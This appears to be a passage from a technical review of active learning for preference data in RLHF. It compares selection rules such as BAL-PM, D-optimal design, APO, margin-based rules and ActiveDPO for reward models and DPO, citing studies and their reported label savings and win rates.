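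Gleave and Irving blamed the similarity of the ensemble's members. They suspected a trade-off, in which staying close to the pretrained model lets fine-tuning work with few labels but also keeps the members similar. They extrapolated that an ensemble of thousands might be enough. The rule of choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near 0.5 had a different problem, because annotators' inconsistency varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

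The experiment also had little room to show a benefit. Even after training on all 92,858 comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five runs could easily fail to detect a modest saving in a range that narrow.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated control tasks. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. However, none of the methods learned to predict those labels well, so the failure may have had little to do with selection.

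### Batches full of near-copies

Melo and colleagues proposed that information gain also failed because BALD scores each comparison separately and so fills its batches with redundant ones. In the earlier example, four ensemble members assign 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 to a disputed pair. The first label of that pair yields 0.53 bits on average. Because that label makes half of the ensemble less credible, a second label adds only 0.21 bits and a third adds 0.12. BALD scores each copy at the full 0.53, so it scores a batch of three copies at 1.59 bits when the batch would yield 0.86. Real pools seldom contain exact copies, but they often contain several pairs of summaries of the same post, and the labels of those pairs may provide much the same information.

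The Reddit pool's 92,858 comparisons come from only about 14,000 distinct posts. In a typical batch selected by BALD, about 70% of the prompts were distinct. In the first batch, a post by someone who worked in a bread depot appeared six times. Melo and colleagues note that BALD sometimes picked the same prompt more than ten times.

Gleave and Irving's result is more likely due to their weak uncertainty estimates than to redundancy. They chose each comparison from only sixteen drawn at random, so one post could rarely dominate a batch.

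### How BAL-PM adds variety

To prevent such redundancy, Melo and colleagues' BAL-PM adds a term for the variety of the chosen prompts to the information gain:

$$\text{score}(x, y_1, y_2) = \text{information gain}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, H(\text{chosen prompts together with } x)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the chosen prompts' distribution in the language model's feature space, so it is higher for more varied prompts. The weight $\beta$ was 0.01 in the main experiments. Nobody knows the shape of this distribution, so Melo and colleagues estimate its entropy from the distances between neighbouring prompts:

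1. Run every prompt through the language model once, and keep the vector that the last layer produces.
2. For each prompt, find the distance to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole dataset. A long distance means that the prompt is unusual.
3. Count the prompts within that distance that the rule has already chosen.
4. Give each prompt a variety score that rises with the distance and falls with the count.
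5. After each choice, update the counts of the prompts nearby and choose again, until the batch is full.

With the settings that Melo and colleagues used, the variety score is

$$e(x) = \log D(x) - \psi\big(n(x) + 1\big)$$

where $D(x)$ is twice the distance from step 2, $n(x)$ is the count from step 3, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first chosen neighbour lowers the score by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. The rule therefore tends to leave a neighbourhood after one choice, but can return if the information gain there is high enough.

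This adds little computation because the vectors and distances need calculating only once, before labelling, and updating a count doesn't require retraining. The distances are measured across the whole pool of prompts because, early in training, too few have been chosen to show which regions are crowded. Using the whole pool saved about 20% of the labels on the Reddit data, compared with a simpler estimator that measures distances only among the chosen prompts, but made no difference on the news summaries.

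### What BAL-PM saved

Melo and colleagues started with 320 labels and added 320 in each of 75 rounds, about 24,000 in all. After each round they retrained their ensemble of small networks from scratch. They scored it by the average log-likelihood of held-out human labels, which is high when the ensemble gives high probability to the annotators' answers and low when it is confidently wrong. They ran everything with five random seeds.

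On 50,719 held-out Reddit comparisons, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection, a label ratio of about 1.5. On 2,284 comparisons of CNN and Daily Mail article summaries, it needed 68% fewer, a ratio of about 3.1. Plain BALD saved nothing on the Reddit data but beat random selection on the news summaries, where BAL-PM overtook it as labels accumulated. On the Reddit data, BAL-PM saved about as much with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters as with the original 7 billion.

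The saving was larger on news even though the pool contained no news articles. A reward model trained on many kinds of post may rely less on the peculiarities of any one kind, and so transfer better to new material. Melo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Training on the 24,000 labels selected by BAL-PM also gave about the same performance as training on all 92,858 labels in the dataset. The saving over random selection may be less than this nearly fourfold difference, because random selection might also have reached that performance well before using the whole dataset.

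Their ablations, which removed or replaced one part of the rule at a time, show that BAL-PM needs both of its terms. Removing the variety term leaves BALD, while removing the information gain leaves a rule that spreads labels over the prompts regardless of the reward models' uncertainty. Both reduced versions did worse on both test sets. Replacing information gain with predictive entropy also did much worse, as expected when human labellers agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

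Melo and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, selecting uncertain pairs whose prompts resembled those already chosen. This was among the weaker rules they tried. Adding the variety term to two other uncertainty scores improved both, so its benefit isn't specific to BALD. Setting the weight $\beta$ ten times too high or too low did little harm, but an error of a hundred times made a noticeable difference.

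Because these results use human labels, they are a better guide to real annotation than most of the larger reported savings. But Melo and colleagues used another 33,083 labelled comparisons to tune BAL-PM and decide when to stop training, which is more than BAL-PM selected. Random selection benefited from the same stopping rule but had no settings to tune. A project with few labels would have to tune BAL-PM on far fewer comparisons.

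They also did not train a language model with the resulting reward models. To argue that a higher log-likelihood leads to better responses, they cite earlier work and add a toy simulation in which each prompt and response is a single number and the reward follows a bell curve. In the simulation, reward models with a higher log-likelihood picked better responses from a set of candidates. Real language models can find responses that a reward model overrates, so needing a third fewer labels for equally good predictions does not guarantee the same saving for equally good answers.

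### Varied features and open outcomes in one score

Shen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Active Reward Modeling* (2025), get variety from D-optimal design, which rewards both open outcomes and varied features, instead of a separate term. They compared two versions of this rule with six alternatives:

| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| D-optimal, current batch only | Open outcomes and varied feature differences |
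| D-optimal with past labels | The same, allowing for what earlier labels cover |
| Predictive entropy | Open outcomes only |
| Design matrix | Varied feature differences only |
| Largest margin | The most one-sided predicted outcomes |
| Coreset | A small set that would train nearly the same model as the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | Information gain of the batch as a whole |
| Random | Nothing |

Shen and colleagues used prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and three language models: Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Existing reward models served as annotators and supplied the labels. The reward model they trained was a small network on top of the language model's representations of the text. For each test prompt, they checked how closely the trained model's ranking of 500 responses matched the annotator's, and how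 highly the annotator scored the response that the trained model ranked first.

The two D-optimal rules did best overall on both datasets and with all three models, and their results varied less between runs. Predictive entropy and the design matrix each capture half of the D-optimal score, and neither alone did as well as the full score. Melo and colleagues had found the same pattern when they removed either half of BAL-PM.

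BatchBALD was less stable than the D-optimal rules, even though it was designed to avoid redundant batches. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because it treats the whole network as uncertain, which requires more assumptions, while the D-optimal rules consider uncertainty only in the last layer. They report learning curves but no label ratios, so it is hard to tell whether the saving was larger or smaller than BAL-PM's.

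The D-optimal rules in these experiments protect against duplicates less than the theory implies. Finding the batch with the largest determinant would mean searching an astronomical number of subsets, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They start with every candidate included, calculate how sensitive the determinant is to each pair's weight, and favour the pairs with the greatest effect. Each pair's score is then proportional to

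$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^{\top} M^{-1} \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is again the difference between the two responses' features and $M$ is the information matrix of all the candidates together. A pair scores highly if it differs from most of the pool, but two identical pairs get identical scores and can both enter the batch. This may be one reason why the D-optimal rules worked better with smaller batches, within a range of 125 to 1,000 labels, although more frequent retraining would help in any case.

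Shen and colleagues also allowed pairs of responses to different prompts, which raised the number of possible pairs per round from 22,500 to about 25 million. The rules still chose from a random 20,000, but the model learned more per label under every rule, with the largest improvement under predictive entropy. This happened even though the test measured only how well the model ranked responses to the same prompt. A likely reason is that two responses to one prompt that seem about equally good are often near-copies, whereas equally good responses to different prompts can have very different features.

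It is less clear that people could supply such labels, because they would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax. A simulated annotator can always compare its two scores, but reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Some of what the rules learned from these labels may therefore have been specific to the simulator.

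### A rare prompt that random selection misses

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts at random can fail even when annotators make almost no mistakes. They construct a dataset of $N$ prompts with two responses each, and a budget of $T$ labels that is much smaller than $N$. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights

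$$\theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

For all but one prompt, the better response's features differ from the other's by $(1, 0)$. For the remaining prompt, they differ by $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. Multiplying either difference by the weights gives the better response a lead of $\alpha/2$.

Random selection will probably never draw the rare prompt. All the labels then inform only the first weight. If they all favour the better response, and the weight vector's length is capped at that of the true one, the best-fitting weights are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights rank the ordinary pairs correctly, but they score the better response to the rare prompt $\alpha/2$ below the worse one, so the system chooses the worse one. Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$, which makes the labels nearly noiseless, and show that this failure has a probability of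 at least $1 - 2T/N$. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, that is at least 90%. A rule that prioritises unexplored directions would choose the rare prompt by its second label.

The proof depends on judging a system by its worst prompt. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the loss on the rare prompt is about 9.2 units of reward, but the average loss per prompt is less than 0.001. The theorem is therefore a reason to seek out rare prompts where a single bad answer could be serious, but it doesn't show that random selection does badly on ordinary prompts.

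Das and colleagues propose active preference optimization (APO), a rule that selects the prompt and response pair whose reward difference has the widest confidence interval. They prove that its worst-case loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of labels $T$ grows, so four times as many labels roughly halve the bound. In their experiments, they dropped the $p(1-p)$ factor to save computation. The simplified rule depends only on the responses' features, so the whole labelling order can be computed before any labels are collected, and the experiments mainly test the effect of coverage.

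The first experiment used film reviews, the small language model GPT-2 and a pool of 5,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on 5% of the pool under APO was more accurate than one trained on 40% under random selection, which implies a label ratio above 8. However, the task was unusually simple, since the reward depended only on how positive the text was, and the labels contained no noise. Das and colleagues then trained language models on the rewards. The APO version used 10% of the pool and beat the random version, which used 40%, by 60 to 40.

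APO again beat random selection 60 to 40 on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 2,000 labels for each method. But the researchers had deliberately built the pool so that random selection would struggle. About 56% of its pairs were near-ties, with a reward difference between −1 and 1, compared with about 43% in the data it was drawn from. With fewer near-ties, APO's advantage might have been smaller.

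### Whether near-ties are worth a label

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that near-ties are often the pairs most worth labelling. They want a reward model that identifies the better response in every pair. A wide confidence interval for the difference in reward does not matter for that goal if the whole interval is above zero, because the better response is already known. When a narrower interval includes zero, it is still uncertain which response is better.

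Their practical rule takes half the width of the confidence interval, subtracts the reward margin and picks the pair with the highest result. Three invented pairs show how it differs from other rules:

| | Estimated reward margin | Half-width of interval | Half-width minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, poorly measured | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Near-tie, poorly measured | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
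| Near-tie, well measured | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

APO would choose the first pair because it has the widest interval. A rule that selects for probabilities near 0.5 would choose the third because it has the smallest margin. Zhao and Jun's rule would choose the second because it is the only pair whose better response is still in doubt.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than one based only on interval width. Suppose there are $d$ pairs with unrelated features, and the true reward difference is 1 in all but one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. Determining which response is better in that hard pair takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels. The rule based on interval width gives every pair about the same number of labels, so it needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ in total, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and an $\epsilon$ of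 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the proof assumes that annotators can judge the same pair repeatedly and give independent answers, whereas most preference datasets have one fixed label per pair.

A mistake on a near-tie also does little harm, since the chosen response is almost as good as the other. Accuracy counts it the same as a serious mistake, so a selection rule designed to improve accuracy may use many labels to correct errors that users would barely notice. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not only find the best one.

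Zhao and Jun tested their practical rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a linear reward model on frozen features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while choosing the smallest margin started slowly and eventually came close to the rule's accuracy. Interval width seems to matter most when there are few labels, and closeness to a tie seems to matter more later.

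Zhao and Jun also had the trained reward models choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, which is closer to practical use than predicting labels. When two larger reward models evaluated the choices, Zhao and Jun's rule did better than all five alternatives under both models at each of three label budgets, but its advantage over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero. This is consistent with near-ties affecting response quality less than accuracy.

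Preferring near-ties can also produce redundant labels. Zhao and Jun simulated 60 easy pairs with varied features and 40 hard pairs that differed from one another almost only in the size and sign of the margin. Their second algorithm, which plans labels in rounds and considers both margin and interval width, beat all five alternatives at 10,048 and 20,000 labels. The rule that always chose the smallest margin did far worse than any other, including random selection. It used most of its labels on the 40 similar pairs, which gave so little information about other feature directions that many of the easy pairs remained uncertain.

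## The case that selection improves direct preference optimization

In studies of reward models, uncertainty estimates come from ensembles or from the features of a trained reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, and training ten copies of a whole language model would take far more compute than training ten small networks on top of one. Researchers who select pairs for DPO therefore usually compute their scores from the one language model they are training. Most report some gain over random selection, often a few points in win rate, but one of the main studies recommends labeling the pairs with the largest reward margins, while another recommends labeling those with the smallest.

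### Uncertainty from a single language model

In DPO, the reward margin of a pair comes from the implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's:

$$m = \beta\left|\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right|$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, the value Muldrew and colleagues used, and training has raised one response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the other's by 6. The margin is then 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9 that the annotator prefers the first response. Before training, the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and the score can't rank the pairs. Accordingly, Muldrew and colleagues found no clear difference between selection rules after the first 128 labels.

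*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) rearranges the formula to show that the margin measures how far training has changed the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. A small margin means the ratio has barely changed. This may be because earlier labels taught the model nothing about such pairs, in which case a new label could be useful, or because they showed that the responses are about equally good. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins is the same as choosing those with the highest predictive entropy, so it also can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

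In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) get a rough ensemble from one model by using dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. They run the model several times with different units off and treat the variation in a response's log-probability as epistemic uncertainty.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients instead. The gradient of a response's implicit reward shows how the reward would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They subtract one response's gradient from the other's to get a vector $g$, and score the pair by

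$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}$$

where $V$ is the sum of $gg^{\top}$ over the pairs selected so far. This resembles D-optimal design, with gradients in place of last-layer features. As an illustration, let $V$ start as the identity matrix and let $g$ have two components. Once the rule has selected a pair with $g = (1, 0)$, another such pair scores only 0.71, while a pair with $g = (0, 1)$ still scores 1. After four pairs in the first direction, a fifth scores 0.45. The score measures how little the earlier choices cover a pair, and it leaves out the predicted probability, so it has no built-in preference for large or small margins.

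### Labelling the pairs with the largest margins

Muldrew and colleagues tested their rule on two tasks, using models with about 800 million parameters. In the first, a GPT-2 model continued IMDB film reviews, and the annotator preferred positive continuations. In the second, a Pythia model summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In each round, the rule selected 128 pairs from about 4,000 review prompts or 2,000 posts, and GPT-4 labelled them. GPT-4 also judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. It compared the reviews with the starting model's and the summaries with human-written ones.

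The researchers ran each version with nine random seeds and reported these average win rates, in per cent:

| Task | Labels | Random | Prompt entropy | Largest margin | Entropy, then largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
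| | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The margin rule gained between 1 and 6 points over random selection. On film reviews, interpolating between the measured results suggests that random selection would need about 450 labels to match the margin rule with 256, or about 1.75 times as many. To match it with 512, random selection would need about 700, or about 1.4 times as many. Prompt entropy alone did not help on film reviews. Adding it to the margin rule helped a little there, but not consistently on summaries, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend the simpler margin rule.

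The gains on film reviews after the first batch are larger than the spread between seeds, but some of the gains on summaries are not. With nine seeds, the standard deviation between runs is three times the reported standard error, or about 3 to 4 points for summaries. The margin rule's gain on summaries was 1 point with 256 labels, 3 points with 384 and 4 points with 512. The 4-point gain is reasonably good evidence of a higher average, but a team that trains only once could easily get no benefit.

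It is surprising that this rule works, because it ranks pairs in the opposite order to information gain. The rule relies on the model making confident errors, and Muldrew and colleagues found many of these among the selected pairs, far more than under random selection.

But DPO gives such pairs a higher average weight only if more than half of the confident predictions are wrong. A model that has learned nothing about the annotator should be wrong about half the time, and one that has learned something should be wrong less often. So the weights don't explain the gain, even early in training, unless the confident predictions are worse than chance.

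A different explanation is that selecting pairs with large margins avoids pairs of nearly identical responses. The DPO update multiplies the weight by the difference between the two responses' gradients. When the responses are almost identical, both that difference and the margin are close to zero, so labeling the pair hardly changes the model. Muldrew and colleagues did not test this.

### Labelling the pairs with the smallest margins

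Yang and colleagues compared selecting the smallest margins, selecting the largest margins and selecting at random in the same system. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which they had already trained on 10,000 examples from the public dataset UltraFeedback, including a first round of DPO. The model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and the reward model PairRM supplied the labels. PairRM and GPT-4 each judged the finished models against GPT-4's answers to the prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test of how well models follow instructions.

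They tested selection by margin at two levels. Within a prompt, they chose one of the 28 possible pairs of responses, while the random baseline used the first two responses. Across prompts, they started with one random pair per prompt and chose which prompts to label. At both levels, selecting the smallest margins did better than random selection, and selecting the largest did worse.

Some of the large-margin labels seem to have made the model worse. In the test across prompts, every selection rule had used the full pool of 20,000 pairs once the last 5,000 were added. The win rate rose markedly under the rule that started with the largest margins, where the last pairs added had the smallest margins, but fell under the rule that started with the smallest, where the last pairs had the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to pairs it was already confident about.

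Yang and colleagues also found that the model's predictions matched PairRM's labels for 61% to 63% of the pairs chosen for large margins and 54% to 55% of those chosen for small ones. About four in ten of the large-margin predictions were therefore wrong, but half would have to be wrong for choosing large margins to raise the average DPO weight.

The advantage of small margins lasted over several rounds. In each of three rounds, the model generated new responses to 10,000 prompts and PairRM labelled 5,000 pairs. The win rate rose every round with the smallest margins, while with random pairs it rose at first but had fallen by the end. The three rounds of small margins also beat a single round that used all 30,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues credit the selection of prompts for this last result, but the three-round version also benefited from an improving model's responses.

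A second study of small margins used human labels. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, presented their score as a way to balance risk and reward, but it also selects the smallest margins. They begin with the two updates that a pair could cause. If $p$ is the predicted probability that annotators prefer the first response, the size of the update is proportional to $1-p$ if they do and to $p$ if they don't. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare returns with risk, divides the mean of these two sizes by their standard deviation. If both outcomes are equally likely, the mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is $|p - 1/2|$, so the score is

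$$\frac{1}{|2p - 1|}$$

The score is 1.25 when $p$ is 0.9 and 5 when $p$ is 0.6, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.5. The size of the gradient difference cancels out, so even a pair of nearly identical responses can get a very high score.

Belakaria and colleagues also tried a version that weights the two outcomes by the model's own predictions. Working through the formula gives

$$\frac{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{|2p - 1|}$$

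This changes the scores but not the ranking. They found that the two versions performed about equally well and concluded that the model's predictions were not needed as a prior. But given the same model and candidates, both versions must select the same pairs, so this comparison can't show whether such a prior is useful.

The experiments used GPT-2, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The labels came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Stanford Human Preferences, which is based on Reddit users' votes on comments. Each update used the best 64 of 384 pairs, for a total of 28,672 labels. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the responses people had preferred. Both versions of the score beat random selection for each model and dataset, with win rates up to 5% higher.

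### Testing explanations for the contradiction

Yang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the stage of training. Muldrew and colleagues started with a model that had no preference training and used at most 768 labels, so its implicit reward had little chance to become accurate. Yang and colleagues started after a first round of DPO and used thousands more labels.

Lin and colleagues' results support this explanation. They tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule on Llama 2, where it did well on both datasets in the first round but later did worse than random selection. They suggest that choosing pairs with large margins reveals errors while the reward estimate is poor, but later mostly selects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini as the annotator: the margin rule improved quickly, then fell behind random selection.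 However, the rule did well on Gemma in Lin and colleagues' tests, so the stage of training can't be the only factor.

Batch size is a weaker explanation. Muldrew and colleagues labelled 3% to 6% of the candidates in each round, while Yang and colleagues often labelled half or more. But Lin and colleagues labelled only 50 of 3,000 pairs per round, and the margin rule still did badly on Llama 2. Belakaria and colleagues used batches of 64 and got gains from choosing pairs with small margins. Neither rule seems to depend on a particular batch size.

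The source of the labels doesn't explain the conflict either. If annotators are inconsistent, selecting small-margin pairs should suffer most, because many of those pairs are near-ties. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4, which was fairly consistent, giving the same answer more than 90% of the time when shown a pair twice. That should have favored small-margin pairs, yet selecting large-margin pairs still beat random selection. Belakaria and colleagues got gains from small-margin pairs with human labels, which are usually less consistent. Label noise may still affect the size of the gains.

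Model size may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that the large-margin rule's advantage disappeared as Pythia grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues found almost no gain from the rule in a 2026 retest on newer models. Selecting small-margin pairs doesn't seem to require a large model, since Belakaria and colleagues also got gains with GPT-2.

The training schedule could also contribute. In each round, Muldrew and colleagues retrained the starting model for 50 to 70 passes over a few hundred labels, which could make it confident about preferences it had barely learned and so produce many of the confident errors their rule depends on. None of these studies ran both margin rules on the same small model from its first preference label, which would be the most direct test. For a model that has already had some preference training, the evidence favours small margins.

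### Scores that account for earlier labels

A margin rule can use many labels on similar pairs because it does not track what earlier labels cover. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts D-optimal design to DPO to avoid this. It treats the language model as linear in its last-layer features, so each pair's information matrix has the same form as in Shen and colleagues' rule, multiplied by $\beta^2$. The rule adds one pair at a time and updates the total information matrix after each choice, so an exact copy of a selected pair immediately loses some of its value, whereas two copies get identical scores in Shen and colleagues' approximation.

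Kveton and colleagues prove that, under this linear assumption, the largest error in the predicted log-odds across all pairs in the pool shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels. The proof requires a sufficiently varied pool, but annotators don't have to judge the same pair repeatedly.

The selection method has two versions. The first buys labels as it goes, and the second sees every label in the pool before it selects a subset. In simulations with image data, the second version needed less than a quarter as many pairs as random selection to reach the same worst-case error. This saves computing but not labeling, because someone has already paid for the labels. The first version, which could save labels, also beat random selection at larger budgets, but by less.

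The results with language models were less clear. Kveton and colleagues used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Phi-3, and selected about 2,000 to 4,000 pairs from a pool of 5,000. At larger budgets, the version that collects labels was among the best three of five methods on margin size and the likelihood of the correct labels. The methods' accuracies showed no clear order, which they attribute to responses of similar quality. Large differences were also unlikely because the largest budget covered about four-fifths of the pool, and they measured accuracy on that same pool. They did not measure win rates.

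Lin and colleagues obtained more consistent results with their gradient score. They trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Gemma (2 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion) to summarize Reddit posts and write long answers to questions. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they used the score to select 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. The labels came from reward models that other developers had trained on human judgements.

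The gradient score led to higher average rewards than random selection, the margin rule or Das and colleagues' APO across the models and datasets, although in one case the rewards were nearly equal by the last round. The comparison with APO is not entirely fair, because APO kept using responses from the starting model while the gradient score used newly generated ones. The reward models that supplied the labels also scored the results, on only 100 prompts per task.

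Longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so an unadjusted score would favour short ones. Lin and colleagues therefore scaled all gradients to the same length. This clearly helped with long answers but made little difference to summaries.

They also showed that the best data can depend on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different example responses and then trained each copy on three separate preference datasets. One dataset was the best of the three for one copy and the worst for the other. Labels selected for one model may therefore be less useful for its successor.

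Mehta and colleagues use their dropout estimates to choose prompts. For each prompt, they estimate upper and lower bounds on the probability that each candidate response beats a typical response from the starting model. The prompt's score is the highest upper bound minus the highest lower bound, so it is large when the value of the best available response is still uncertain. They then pair the response that has the highest upper bound with a random one. A response that is certainly poor contributes little to the score, even if it is uncertain how poor, much as in double Thompson sampling.

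Mehta and colleagues ran eight experiments with GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, with labels from GPT-4o mini. The prompts came from the two datasets that Belakaria and colleagues later used, and from two new ones. In one new dataset, models wrote haikus on request. The other used questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and rewarded models for giving no answer instead of a wrong one. Active selection generally did better than random selection later in training, by more than 13% at best. On the quiz questions, active selection taught models to withhold wrong answers somewhat more often, though they rarely withheld an answer under either method. Mehta and colleagues describe their results as somewhat noisy with high standard errors, because they could not afford many repeated runs.

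### Asking only about uncertain pairs

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) go through the pairs in order instead of ranking them, and collect a label only when the estimated uncertainty about a pair is above a threshold. For the other pairs, the model trains on its own predicted labels. Because these labels always agree with the model's predictions, DPO gives them relatively little weight.

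Ji and colleagues prove that a related algorithm with a linear reward needs at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$ labels, ignoring logarithms, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. This bound does not grow with the number of prompts, so the algorithm eventually requests almost no new labels. But halving the smallest gap quadruples the bound, and language models often produce responses that are almost equally good.

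They trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Their method used about half of the labels and scored 0.35% higher than ordinary DPO on a collection of general knowledge and reasoning tests. A difference that small could easily come from chance, so the two methods did about equally well. The experiment doesn't give a label ratio, because the baseline was DPO with all the labels, not a random half of them. Random selection might also have done well with half the labels, especially if the model had labelled the rest itself.

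The table compares the five studies that followed other approaches than Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule or Yang and colleagues' direct comparison of margins:

| Study | Selection score | Models | Labels | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Uncertainty about a prompt's best response, from dropout | GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini, for a fraction of the prompts in each dataset | Random | Over 13% at best, with high standard errors |
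| Ji and colleagues | Uncertainty above a threshold | Zephyr 7B | GPT-4, about half of 62,000 | DPO with all labels | 0.35% on general tests |
| Kveton and colleagues | D-optimal design on last-layer features | Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3 | GPT-4, about 2,000 to 4,000 | Random, APO and largest margin | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Belakaria and colleagues | Sharpe ratio, equivalent to smallest margin | GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3 8B | People, 28,672 | Random | Up to 5% in win rate |
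| Lin and colleagues | Gradient difference not covered by earlier choices | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Qwen3 4B | Reward models trained on human labels, 50 per round | Random, APO and largest margin | Higher average reward, nearly level in one case |

Only Belakaria and colleagues trained directly on human labels. Their 5% gain is the largest among six combinations of model and dataset. They used a fixed pool of existing responses because people had not judged any new ones. All the DPO studies in which the model kept generating new responses used simulated annotators.

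## The case that random selection is about as good

Muldrew and colleagues developed their margin rule on small models with a few hundred labels. In 2026, Oh and colleagues tested almost the same rule on newer and larger models and found no consistent advantage over random selection. Where training was stable, random selection usually did better.

### A retest on newer models

The four models were Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 billion, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Oh and colleagues took prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback, 10,000 examples from each. They first trained each model for one pass on the preferred responses in the dataset. This fine-tuned model was the starting point for DPO and the baseline in the final comparison.

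DPO then ran for 625 steps with batches of 64. The current model wrote several responses to each prompt, a selection rule chose pairs, and a simulated annotator labelled them. The active rule, which Oh and colleagues call active preference learning (APL), was the version that filters prompts by response entropy before choosing the pairs with the largest margins. It had the same label budget as random selection, but each round took about twenty times as long.

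Six models served as annotators. Oh and colleagues deliberately chose one weak annotator, the small reward model DeBERTa. Skywork is a stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters, and Beaver, with 7 billion, specializes in safety. The other three were the nano, mini and standard versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The model that supplied the labels also judged the final win rate. As a check independent of this judge, Oh and colleagues measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

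The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each run with three random seeds. The table shows ten of them, including the largest lead for each method. Win rates are means across seeds, with standard deviations, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
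| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.855 ± 0.029 | 0.785 ± 0.052 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.851 ± 0.012 | 0.664 ± 0.010 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| | Gemma 2B | 0.685 ± 0.022 | 0.651 ± 0.031 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.609 ± 0.032 | 0.615 ± 0.017 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.737 ± 0.387 | 0.965 ± 0.003 | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| | Gemma 2B | 0.789 ± 0.323 | 0.974 ± 0.004 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
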